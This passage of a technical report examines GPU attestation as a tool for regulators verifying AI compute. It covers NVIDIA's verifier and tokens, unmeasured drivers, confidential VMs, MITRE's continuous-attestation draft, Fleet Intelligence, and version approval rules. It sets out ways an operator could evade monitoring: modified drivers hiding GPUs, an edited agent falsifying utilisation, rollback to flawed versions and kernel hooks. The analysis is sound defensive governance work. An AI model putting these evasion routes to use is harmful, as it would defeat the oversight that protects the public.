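Before using the two manifests, the verifier checks their format, versions, signatures and certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The manifests share the same numbered positions, so it also confirms that no position has an active value in both. Then it compares each record in the report with the values the manifests allow.

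NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU from these queries, according to its privacy notice for the service. Operators of secret facilities may object, although a regulator would probably want much the same information.

### Pass or fail

The verifier can run on the operator's machine or as a remote service at NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* shows that even the local version downloads manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, the verifier's result follows an internet standard, RFC 9711, and consists of one token for the whole request and another for each device. A token is a short signed file of statements called claims. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about 30 claims for each GPU, and the table shows the ones a regulator would need most.

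| Claim | What it records |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the manifests |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the right nonce |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | Whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report |
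| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` and `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The driver and VBIOS versions |
| `secboot` and `dbgstat` | Whether secure boot and debugging are switched on |
| `hwmodel` and `ueid` | The GPU's model and its unique identifier |

Other claims give the status and expiry date of the certificates. The token does not include the 64 hashes. The first version of NVIDIA's remote service listed the records that did not match, with their actual and expected values, but the current list of claims has no such field. A regulator investigating a failure would want that detail, so it should require the operator to keep the original report as well as the token.

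In August 2024, the GitHub user clauverjat posted the log of a successful test on one GPU (*Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*). The verifier checked the GPU's certificates, the nonce and the report's signature. It then downloaded and checked the manifests for driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9f.00.01, compared the measurements and recorded "GPU is in expected state". The verifier ran on the same machine as the GPU. That suits a customer checking a rented GPU, but a regulator could not rely on a pass from a computer the operator controls.

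NVIDIA's remote service would be safer for a regulator because it signs the result itself. According to the 2023 white paper, the token has an expiry time, and the service stores each nonce for 24 hours to refuse repeated requests from the same GPU. The paper also describes a policy step after the comparison, in which the verifier can accept a GPU despite a known mismatch. If the service still works this way, a pass means that the GPU met NVIDIA's policy, which could be less strict than an exact match. The regulator should therefore check `measres` as well as the overall result.

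A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Google Cloud warns customers that attestation may fail with a mismatch in record 9, and says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. Fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine clears the problem, but rebooting from inside it does not. A regulator could allow a restart and a second attempt, then investigate machines that fail again.

In confidential-computing mode, a GPU accepts no work until someone marks it as ready. NVIDIA's toolkit does not do this automatically when the GPU passes attestation, so the customer or its management software decides whether to do it. When the mode is off, the GPU has no ready state to set, and it keeps running even if it fails attestation.

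### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has approved one version of each of three firmware components. Someone has bypassed the signature check and loaded an altered VBIOS that still gives the approved version number. The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of the 96 in a real SHA-384 hash.

| Record | Component | Value in the manifest | Value in the GPU's report |
|---|---|---|---|
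| 1 | First mutable code | 7C1E | 7C1E |
| 2 | VBIOS | 40B9 | D36A |
| 3 | GPU management firmware | E2D5 | E2D5 |

The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It sends the nonce 5521 and finds 5521 in the report, so the report is new.
2. It finds that all five certificates are valid and that NVIDIA has revoked none of them, so the attestation key belongs to a genuine GPU.
3. It finds that the signature is valid, so nobody has changed the report since the GPU signed it.
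4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions in the report, downloads the manifests for those versions and confirms that NVIDIA signed them.
5. It compares the records. Records 1 and 3 match, but record 2 should be 40B9 and is D36A. The attestation fails.

Every step before the comparison succeeds because the GPU is genuine and its report is accurate. The operator cannot hide the mismatch by changing D36A to 40B9 in the report, because that would invalidate the signature. Sending a report from before the alteration would also fail, because its nonce would be old. The verifier cannot tell from the two hashes how large the alteration was, because correcting one character in a file changes its hash as thoroughly as adding a hidden function.

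If someone had altered the first mutable code instead, the attestation key would probably have changed too. The new key's certificate would then contain a different firmware identifier.

Suppose the operator installs an older VBIOS that NVIDIA signed but the regulator has not approved. The report gives the older version number, so the verifier downloads the manifest for that version. All three records match, and the GPU passes. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare the version numbers in the result with its own list.

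### Chained hashes and separate records

In the example, each component has its own record. A host computer usually combines its measurements in a chain, using the TPM's extend rule. In symbols:

new = H(old || H(component))

The sign || means that the two values are joined end to end. If the register starts at 0000, the three components might produce these values, again invented:

| | Start | After component 1 | After component 2 | After component 3 |
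|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | 0000 | 91AF | 2D07 | B8C4 |
| Altered component 2 | 0000 | 91AF | 66E1 | 0F5B |

The final values differ even though component 3 is the same in both cases. A verifier that receives only 0F5B can detect a change but can't identify which component changed without a log of the individual hashes. It can check the log by applying the same rule to the logged hashes. If the result matches the signed final value, the log is complete and in the right order.

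A chain can cover any number of components in one small register, which suits a host that loads many programs. For example, Google Cloud's guide explains that in virtual machines protected by Intel processors, the processor measures the initial firmware into one register, and measurements of the rest of the boot sequence go into other registers that software can extend.

Separate records are easier to interpret. NVIDIA says the manifest for its ConnectX-7 network card has one hash for each of four levels of boot firmware, so a mismatch shows which level changed. The H100 combines the two methods. It has 64 separate records, but its firmware can extend a record in the same way as a TPM register, so one record can summarise several related states.

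This choice affects how many reference values a regulator would need. If it approved five versions of each of three components, in any combination, separate records would require 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 values. A single chained value would require 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, unless the verifier also had the log.

### What a pass establishes

A pass is strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU recently signed measurements matching NVIDIA's published values for the versions in the report. The check does not assess the firmware's quality, so a release with a serious security flaw will keep passing unless NVIDIA revokes its manifest or the regulator removes it from the approved list.

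According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, because a cloud customer mainly wants to check a machine before sending it secrets. A regulator would want to repeat the check, since an operator could pass it and then restart the machine with different firmware.

Frequent checks seem practical. Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and users of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, attests the GPUs daily or on demand. A program on each server collects the GPU's evidence and sends it to NVIDIA, and the service shows the customer the results. NVIDIA says the service can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although it also monitors the older Hopper generation. A regulator would need another way to check Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

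### AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), with contributors from Google, Microsoft, Intel and other companies, describes much the same basic procedure for any device in a server, not just NVIDIA's. The procedure allows checks at any point in a device's life, including periodically while it is in service.

An outsider can use such a design only if the manufacturer provides a way to request a report and publishes the reference values. NVIDIA does both. As of late 2026, no other main supplier of AI accelerators appears to offer as complete a public service.

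AMD's server processors already produce signed attestation reports that cloud customers use to check confidential virtual machines. Those reports cover the processor and the virtual machine, but not AMD's Instinct accelerators. *cgpu attest*, an independent tool that checks several NVIDIA models, lists support for AMD's confidential GPUs only as planned. This is weak evidence that AMD's hardware lacks the ability, because the hardware could have a feature that the tool doesn't yet support.

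Google's published account of attestation in its own data centres does not mention TPUs. The GPU attestation that Google Cloud offers customers is for NVIDIA hardware. To check Google's internal attestation, an outside regulator would need access to both the attestation reports and Google's signed policies.

Amazon Web Services lets customers attest virtual machines, but this identifies the software that the virtual machine started with, not the firmware on a Trainium accelerator. Amazon and Huawei do not seem to publish reference values for their Trainium and Ascend chips. Either company may have an internal system, so the chips may still be able to attest their firmware.

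Technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for other kinds of AI accelerator, and note that researchers can generally customise that hardware more freely than GPUs. A regulator could make attestation and published reference values a condition of approving a chip. This would put the most pressure on suppliers that have so far had little reason to publish either, such as Google and Amazon, which run many of their own accelerators. In those cases, the company under inspection would also supply the reference values.

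## Are the driver and the monitoring software covered by that proof?

A GPU's attestation report covers neither the kernel driver on the host nor any monitoring program running alongside it. NVIDIA's "driver" manifest describes only firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, so an operator could change the driver itself and the GPU would still pass attestation.

### A modified driver that passed

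In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user studying Hopper GPUs describes loading a modified kernel driver for another experiment. The user had assumed that the manifest held hashes of the driver's own files, and was surprised when verification still passed. A reply explained that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

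The user's experiment is better evidence than the forum reply, which is weak authority whoever wrote it. Other documentation is consistent with both. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for confidential servers, puts the driver inside a virtual machine and requires a separate check of the machine's hash. Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the host's owner cannot read or change. The GPU also needs measurements from the CPU.

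The driver sits between the GPU and everything else on the server, submitting jobs to the GPU and reporting GPU usage to monitoring programs. A modified driver could not forge the GPU's signed report, but it could give a monitoring program false figures or leave a GPU off the list. Because NVIDIA publishes the driver's source code, an operator could make such a version without inside access.

### Measuring the driver through the CPU

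The usual remedy is to run the driver in a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system cannot read or alter it. The processor also measures what the virtual machine starts with and signs a report of the result. If the virtual machine's image contains the driver and the monitoring program, the CPU's report can cover both.

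The forum user suggested two Linux features that could extend the measurement to the driver. One is dm-verity, which checks every block of a read-only disk against a single "root hash". The other is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs and kernel modules as they load. In an image built with dm-verity, the chain would run as follows:

1. The CPU hashes the virtual machine's initial firmware.
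2. That firmware hashes the operating system's kernel and its start-up settings, which include the root hash of the disk.
3. The kernel checks each block it reads from the disk, so nobody can change the driver or the monitoring program on it without changing the root hash.
4. The driver starts and sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
5. A program in the virtual machine requests a report from the CPU and another from the GPU, and sends both to the verifier.

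NVIDIA's checklist describes a deployment of this kind. The host has no NVIDIA driver, and the virtual machine that has one offers no remote login or administrator's command line. An operator who accepted that image could switch the whole machine off but could not easily stop the monitoring program while keeping the GPU working. The checklist also includes tests that must fail, such as starting a modified image or using a GPU that is not in confidential mode. A regulator could run the same tests before accepting a deployment.

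A regulator needs to know whether the driver is the approved one, but does not need the secrecy that confidential mode provides. Ordinary measured boot can also identify the driver, without confidential mode's slowdown. The host's TPM would record the boot sequence, and IMA would add the driver when it loaded. However, the operator would still administer the host and could interfere with programs after they had loaded, and there would be no encrypted session linking the GPU to the host.

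### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

Intel offers a service that checks both reports. A program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and from up to eight GPUs and sends it all in one request. Intel verifies the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's answer and includes the answer in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, so a regulator should not treat one missing token as evasion. Intel can also run NVIDIA's verifier locally, which makes such outages less of a problem.

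Two valid reports could come from different occasions, or from different machines. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, deal with this by linking the nonces. Their framework is a public draft by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It requires the verifier to be able to recompute the GPU's nonce from the inputs that produced the CPU's nonce. For example:

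GPU nonce = H(verifier's challenge || virtual machine's public key)

The verifier has both inputs and can calculate the expected nonce, so an operator could not combine today's CPU report with a GPU report saved yesterday.

A matching nonce doesn't prove that the CPU and the GPU are in the same server, because an operator could pass the nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return its report. Intel's procedure even allows the GPU to be in a remote server. The software in the virtual machine provides a stronger link between the two. If the CPU's report shows that the approved image started, and that image requests reports only from GPUs with which it has an encrypted session, the verifier has good reason to believe that the reports belong together. The regulator would therefore have to examine how the image collects evidence as well as which driver it contains.

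For a server with several GPUs, Spina and colleagues require a separate report from each one, and the whole server fails if any GPU does. They also want each GPU's evidence to show that confidential mode is on. Intel's sample token has no separate field for this, so a regulator that required confidential mode would need to decide how the verifier should check for it.

### Who supplies the reference values for the image?

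NVIDIA can publish hashes for its firmware because every customer receives the same files. But a virtual machine image contains an operating system, a monitoring program and settings that differ between operators, and changing any of them changes the hash. NVIDIA therefore requires someone to register the hash of each image with a reference value service before a key server releases production keys. NVIDIA lists the confidential-computing software provider and the platform operator as responsible for that layer.

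This works for a company that wants to protect its own model. Under an approved-software rule, however, the operator would help set the standard used to inspect it. It could register the hash of an image with an altered driver, and the CPU would correctly report that the altered image was running.

Spina and colleagues address a similar problem, in which an insider with valid credentials tries to deploy a compromised kernel. They divide the reference values into two sets. The platform vendor defines the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, while the customer defines the values for its own applications. The verifier must be able to tell the two sets apart, for example by their signing keys, and the customer cannot override the vendor's values. A regulator could define the vendor's set itself, or require the vendor to use only values that the regulator had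 approved.

NVIDIA's checklist separates the virtual machine's image from the application's container, and each has its own hash and owner. The regulator could use the same division, approving an image that contains the kernel, the driver and the monitoring program and letting the operator run any container on top. The regulator would not need to approve anyone's model or training code, but operators would have to use a standard image or submit their own for approval.

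### The performance cost on Blackwell

How much confidential mode slows a GPU depends mainly on how the job is written and how much data the GPUs exchange. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai. The table shows their main results.

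| Job | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software as shipped | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | About 24% |

The large slowdown for standard inference software is avoidable. In confidential mode, each task that the CPU sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which raised the time per task from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The mode also forces some data transfers to finish before the next step can start. Software that bundles tasks and schedules transfers so that later steps don't wait for them removes nearly all of the slowdown on a single GPU.

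Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and that traffic is encrypted too. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10% to 18%, and better software cannot recover the loss. A 10% to 13% slowdown would add about 9 to 12 days to a 90-day training run. That would be a substantial expense for a large developer, and proposals such as Shavit's mainly concern large training runs.

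The slowdown for such runs is probably larger than Asad and Grunseid measured, because they tested only one server and such runs use many. Confidential mode stops network cards from writing directly into a GPU's memory, so data travelling between servers has to pass through the CPUs. A newer standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines may remove this detour, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure how long attestation takes.

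Confidential mode also limits what a monitoring program can measure. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and precise timing of the GPU's work so that neither can leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid could still record power use and utilisation, but a monitor that relied on a detailed trace of the GPU's operations, perhaps to tell training from inference, would need another source of data.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

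Fleet Intelligence is probably the closest existing product to the monitoring component that a regulator might require. Customers choose whether to install it, and its agent (the program on each server) is open source. The agent sends data on power, temperature, errors and utilisation to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA said when it announced the service that the agent is read-only and cannot change how the GPU works.

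By default, the agent sends health data every minute and an inventory of the machine every hour, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The operator can shorten the interval between attestations from 24 hours to five minutes. Each attestation compares the GPU's signed measurements with the manifests that NVIDIA publishes for the VBIOS.

The daily check therefore covers the GPU's firmware but not the agent. An operator could edit the open-source agent to halve every utilisation figure, and the check would still pass because the firmware had not changed. The GPU signs the firmware measurements, but NVIDIA does not describe a signature on the utilisation or power data. Customers can read the published source code to see what the agent collects, but a regulator can't use it to tell which version a distant server is running.

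Fleet Intelligence monitors data-centre GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, but its integrity checks need a Blackwell or newer GPU and, according to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, work only with confidential mode off. The usual way to verify the driver, through the CPU's report, requires confidential mode, so a regulator could not combine it with these checks. The regulator could instead use a different monitoring program inside the virtual machine, perhaps one built with NVIDIA's attestation toolkit, or leave confidential mode off and measure the host through its TPM.

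Fleet Intelligence leaves the operator in control of the monitoring agent. Anyone with administrator rights can stop the agent, turn off attestation with one setting or exclude particular kinds of data. They can also remove the machine from the service, after which the agent sends NVIDIA nothing, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. Even the location shown for a server is a label that the operator gives the agent during enrolment, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, and NVIDIA has not checked it.

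A regulator could require operators to leave all of these settings on. It would then notice when an agent stopped, because newer versions regularly signal that the agent is running. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes also list an inventory report that operators can request as a PDF signed by NVIDIA. The signature would stop an operator from editing the report before handing it over, but the report could still be incomplete, because NVIDIA can only include what the agents sent.

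### What an attested monitor could still miss

Even if a regulator solved these problems, so that every server ran an approved monitoring program and the CPU's report covered it, the program would still depend on the information it received. On an ordinary server, the Fleet Intelligence agent gets its GPU data through NVIDIA's management libraries, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, and those libraries rely on the driver. If the driver does not show a GPU to the libraries, the agent cannot report on it. NVIDIA once fixed a fault in which one invisible GPU stopped the agent from sending a server's initial inventory. The agent now reports the GPUs it can detect and continues running. That is sensible for a maintenance tool, but a regulator would want an alarm when a GPU is missing.

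Running an approved driver inside a confidential virtual machine would remove the risk that the driver gives a false answer, but the virtual machine can access only the GPUs that the host assigns to it. An operator with eight GPUs in a server could assign four to the approved machine and use the other four elsewhere, and the monitor would correctly report four. NVIDIA's checklist requires all GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode, but a program inside the virtual machine may have no way to confirm this for GPUs it cannot reach.

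The same applies to whole servers. Fleet Intelligence shows only the machines that an operator has enrolled. An accelerator in an unlisted building is never checked, so no failure is recorded. To find it, the regulator would have to compare the reports with sales records. If an operator had bought 10,000 GPUs and 9,400 sent valid reports, the regulator would know to ask about the other 600. Those might be broken, in storage, resold or running unapproved software, and the regulator could not tell which from the 9,400 valid reports.

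This comparison needs reliable identifiers. An earlier release of Fleet Intelligence sometimes displayed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, a fault NVIDIA has since corrected. In a regulator's register, the same fault might have looked like one chip reporting for two. The unique identifier in the GPU's attestation result would be safer, because the verifier obtains it from signed evidence.

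Passing a daily check also shows only that the approved firmware was on the GPU at one moment each day. If the operator knew when the check would come, it could run other software between checks and restore the approved version in time. Random checks would make this much riskier for the operator. Suppose the regulator checked once a day at a random time, and the operator ran unapproved software for six hours a day. Each check would have a 25% chance of falling within those hours. The chance of missing them ten days in a row would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the regulator would have a 94% chance of catching the operator within ten days. This assumes that the operator has too little time to restore the approved software after the request arrives, so the regulator would have to set a short deadline for responding.

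Even frequent checks would miss an attack that alters the kernel only in memory, because every report would contain the same start-up hashes. Detecting such an attack requires measuring the system while it runs.

### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

The framework by Spina and colleagues is designed to take these new measurements. They criticise the common practice of checking a confidential machine when it starts and assuming it stays sound. Their May 2026 draft divides the evidence into three layers, each used to answer a different question.

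| Layer | Question | Main evidence | When the system collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware? | Signed reports from the CPU and GPUs | Mainly at start-up |
| Image | Is the loaded software the intended software? | Hashes and signatures of the kernel, containers and programs | At start-up and when a container starts or changes |
| Runtime | Has the running system stayed as it should be? | Checks of kernel memory, new programs and network connections | Every 60 seconds by default, or on demand |

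The runtime checks most relevant to the driver are those on the kernel. The system compares the list of loaded kernel modules with an approved list, which would catch an extra module loaded after start-up. It also hashes the tables that direct programs to the kernel's functions, because attackers often alter these tables to hide their activity. More advanced tools can examine the wider structure of the kernel's memory. For the monitoring program and other applications, the system records every new process and outgoing connection and compares them with what is expected.

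A separate component inside or next to the protected environment checks the evidence and sends out only a signed verdict for each layer. If no report arrives for two intervals, which is two minutes at the default setting, the system treats the machine as failed. After a restart, the machine has to pass every check again. These rules would make it harder for an operator to switch to unapproved software and back without leaving a record.

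Keeping the evidence inside the machine protects the operator's privacy and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory across a network, but it also prevents the regulator from repeating the judgement later. A badly configured checker could sign false passes, so Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the checker's configuration in the evidence. A regulator would need to approve that configuration too. In their scheme, the company running the application sets the rules for runtime behaviour, including the list of expected programs and connections. That would give the company too much leeway if it were also the one under inspection.

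The runtime checks have acknowledged gaps. Linux has debugging features that can attach extra code to almost any kernel function without altering the tables or the module list. An attacker with enough privilege could use these features to redirect the kernel without the basic checks detecting it. The framework allows a product to omit the additional check for this, as long as the omission is disclosed. File hashes also work poorly for programs in languages such as Python, because these programs can load or generate code as they run. This is a significant weakness for AI, since much training and inference software uses Python.

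The draft explicitly excludes several risks:

- A host can cut off a virtual machine's network or shut it down, so silence does not prove that the software changed.
- Undiscovered flaws may let one program infer another's secrets from the processor's behaviour.
- Approved software may contain flaws of its own, and the framework can only try to detect the consequences.
- An attacker may change a program's data without changing its code. For a monitoring program, this could mean lowering a usage counter in memory while every hash stayed the same.
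- Physical attacks are the cloud provider's responsibility, although under an approved-software rule the provider may be the suspect.

The framework covers the GPU less thoroughly than the CPU. Its section on GPU attestation offers guidance rather than binding requirements. The framework leaves evidence of what the GPU is doing, such as its memory access patterns, for future work with manufacturers, along with attestation of training jobs that span many servers. A regulator could use the framework to check that the server's kernel and monitoring program remained intact, but not to confirm independently that the monitor reported the GPU's work accurately.

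Frequent GPU reports would also create a lot of data. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs produces 100,000 reports a day if each GPU reports daily, but 144 million if each reports every minute. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether their systems can handle such rates. A regulator might reasonably run the kernel checks every minute and request GPU reports less often, at random times.

The table below shows how far current methods cover each layer of an NVIDIA server. "Confidential VM" means a confidential virtual machine whose image contains the driver and the monitoring program.

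| Layer | Measured? | By whom? | Reference values public? | Checked while running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Yes | The GPU | Yes, from NVIDIA | Through repeated GPU reports |
| GPU firmware loaded by the driver | Yes | The GPU | Yes, from NVIDIA | Through repeated GPU reports |
| Kernel driver on an ordinary host | Only if the operator sets up measured boot and IMA | The host's boot software and kernel, with a TPM | No standard set | IMA can record newly loaded modules |
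| Kernel driver in a confidential VM | Yes, as part of the image | The CPU and the VM's boot software | No standard set; the image's supplier or operator registers them | Only with added kernel checks |
| Fleet Intelligence agent on an ordinary host | Not by the service's integrity check | Nobody, unless the host measures it | No standard set, though the source code is public | A signal shows that an agent is running, not that it is unmodified |
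| Monitoring program in a confidential VM | Yes, as part of the image | The CPU and the VM's boot software | No standard set; the image's supplier or operator registers them | Only with added runtime checks |
| AI application | Only if its container or files are on the list to measure | Software in the VM | Usually not; the application's owner supplies them | Partly, by watching processes and connections |
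| Work running on the GPU | No | Nobody | None | Utilisation and power data only, which the GPU does not sign |

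## What does it take to keep a list of approved versions current?

A regulator that approved a set of versions today would probably have to revise the list within weeks. Each new driver or VBIOS release has new measurements and needs its own manifest. The regulator would also have to remove any approved version that turned out to have serious flaws.

### Changes that require new reference values

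NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists the events after which an operator of confidential servers must act.

| Change | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Update to the firmware, host kernel, hypervisor or driver | Check that NVIDIA supports the combination, and update the reference values before releasing production keys |
| Update to the virtual machine's image, bootloader or attestation program | Take new measurements, approve the change and keep the old values in case of a rollback |
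| New model files or a new model key | Register the new details and retire old keys |
| Update to the verifier or key server | Run tests that should pass and tests that should fail |
| Emergency disablement | Have a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure |

The first two rows matter most to a regulator. A verifier without reference values for a new driver will fail a sound machine, so it needs those values before the driver is installed.

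Versions also depend on each other. To run driver 580.65.06 in confidential mode, NVIDIA (2025) required at least VBIOS version 96.00.D9.00 on the H100 and 96.00.5E.00.02 on the H800. Approving a driver could therefore force some operators to update the VBIOS too, and the regulator would need to approve combinations that work together.

### The pace of releases

NVIDIA develops its data-centre drivers in numbered branches and starts a new one about every quarter. Two branches a year are meant for production use and get quarterly fixes for a year. Some get long-term support for three years. A regulator could reduce its work by approving only long-term branches such as R580, which NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists as supported until June 2028. An earlier copy of the table gave August 2028, so the regulator should not base its deadlines on these dates.

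Even a long-term branch changes often. R580 began in August 2025, and NVIDIA (2026) published the tenth edition of its release notes on 15 June, which is about one a month. At least two of the ten were for Windows only. Across three branches, NVIDIA's release notes show at least six Linux drivers in the first half of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Linux driver |
|---|---|
| 13 January | 570.211.01 |
| 9 February | 580.126.16 |
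| 24 March | 595.58.03 |
| 28 April | 580.159.03 and 595.71.05 |
| 15 June | 580.167.08 |

NVIDIA published two security bulletins on these drivers in the same period. The January bulletin covered data-centre products as well as gaming cards, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Vulnerabilities Allows Code Execution and Privilege Escalation*. The May bulletin covered 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst flaw was in the Linux driver and could let an attacker run code with higher privileges. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed its severity as 8.8 out of 10.

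In both cases the fix came out before the announcement. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the May fix to 28 April. In the January case, NVIDIA released Windows driver 582.16, which contained the fix, 20 days before the bulletin (NVIDIA, 2026). A regulator that relied on public bulletins would not know that a release was urgent when it arrived. Attackers might work it out sooner, since the kernel driver's source code is public and they can compare the old version with the new one. The regulator would therefore want advance notice from the manufacturer.

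The list would change even more often if it included network equipment. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) reported flaws in NVIDIA's switch software on 19 August, and the Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reported more in NVIDIA's network management product a week later.

### Three approval rules

A regulator could approve each version by name, set a minimum version, or accept any version that the manufacturer has signed and not revoked. These three rules differ most when an urgent fix appears.

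| | Exact list | Minimum version | Signed and not revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed version on the day of release | Fails until the regulator adds it | Passes | Passes |
| The flawed version on that day | Passes until the regulator removes it | Passes until the regulator raises the minimum | Passes until the manufacturer revokes it |
| Return to an older version | Possible if it is still on the list | Possible down to the minimum | Possible to any version not revoked |

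Only the exact list lets the regulator examine every version before anyone runs it, but operators must wait for each review. If the regulator took 30 days to review the driver of 28 April, operators would have to choose until 28 May between running a driver with a serious flaw and breaking the rule by installing the fix.

A minimum version avoids this delay because a fix normally has a higher number than the version it replaces. But one minimum for all driver branches would not work. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* gives a separate threshold for each branch for the worst of the May flaws. On the R595 branch, every version below 595.71.05 had the flaw. A single minimum set in the R580 branch would have accepted 595.58.03 because its number is higher, even though it has the flaw. The regulator would need a minimum for each driver branch and a VBIOS minimum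 for each GPU model.

The third rule needs the least work, since NVIDIA's verifier already applies it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that if NVIDIA has revoked a manifest's certificate, the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. However, NVIDIA decides which certificates to revoke, and it may want to keep supporting customers on an old version that a regulator considers unsafe.

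NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which is an intermediate status. Its local verifier has an option to continue despite a hold, with a warning in the result. A regulator could allow a grace period by accepting such results for a fixed number of days.

### Returning to an older version

Operators sometimes have good reasons to return to an earlier version, such as when an update makes jobs crash, so NVIDIA tells them to keep the old reference values for virtual machine images. But an operator could also deliberately return to a flawed version and use the flaw to interfere with monitoring. As with the older VBIOS in the worked example, the GPU would still pass unless the verifier's rule excluded that version.

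Some firmware updates are hard to undo. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that confidential-computing users running firmware version 1.8.0 or later on its eight-GPU Hopper systems have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This helps against deliberate rollback, but if the regulator found a flaw in 1.8.0, it could not simply tell everyone to go back to 1.7.1.

The withdrawal of a version also takes time to reach every verifier. An example response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the revocation service is valid for one day. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, a verifier can store responses for a period its owner chooses. For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local server that stores manifests and revocation data. Such a site could keep accepting a withdrawn version until someone updated the server.

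Revocation can also be too broad. An IETF wiki page describes a single certificate, valid for 15 years, for the key that signs the ConnectX-7 network card's manifests. Revoking that certificate would apparently withdraw the manifests for good versions along with the bad one. A regulator would do better to keep its own list, with an end date for each version, and apply it at a verifier it controls. Removing a version from the list would then take effect at the next check.

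### Memory repairs that made GPUs fail

Some GPUs have failed attestation because of a legitimate repair. Hopper GPUs use HBM3, a fast type of memory divided into channels. If a channel is faulty, NVIDIA can permanently switch it off during pre-return diagnostics by burning fuses on the chip. The GPU then works normally, and the customer may not need to return it.

The repair changes the GPU's hardware configuration, which is part of what the GPU measures. Drivers before 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as valid, so repaired GPUs could fail with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA's advisory names five affected versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. NVIDIA says the failures are "not a security vulnerability" and recommends upgrading to 550.127.05 or later.

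One of the affected versions, 550.90.07, is the driver that passed in clauverjat's test, presumably because that GPU had no repaired memory. The same approved driver could therefore pass on one GPU and fail on another. Under an exact list that included only 550.90.07, the owner of a repaired GPU could not have complied, because that driver failed, restarting could not restore the burned fuses, and the driver that solved the problem was not on the list.

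NVIDIA suggests customers refer their security teams to the advisory when this happens. A regulator should ask for more, because an operator who had tampered with a GPU could give the same explanation. The regulator could ask for the repair record and check that the mismatch was in the hardware measurements.

### False alarms in a fleet of 100,000

Even a low rate of harmless mismatches produces many alarms in a large fleet. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 accelerators once a day, and 0.1 per cent of the checks end in a harmless mismatch:

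100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day

Suppose also that five accelerators are running unapproved software and fail every day. Only 5 of the 105 daily alarms, or just under 5 per cent, would be genuine.

Automatic shutdown would mostly punish honest operators. If harmless mismatches occurred at random, with a 0.1 per cent chance per accelerator per day, about 31 per cent of the accelerators would shut down wrongly at least once a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). A training run on 10,000 accelerators would lose about ten a day, and each loss could interrupt the whole run because the accelerators work in step. In Spina and colleagues' framework, a server fails if any of its GPUs fails. With eight GPUs per server, the 100 alarms a day would stop nearly 800 GPUs.

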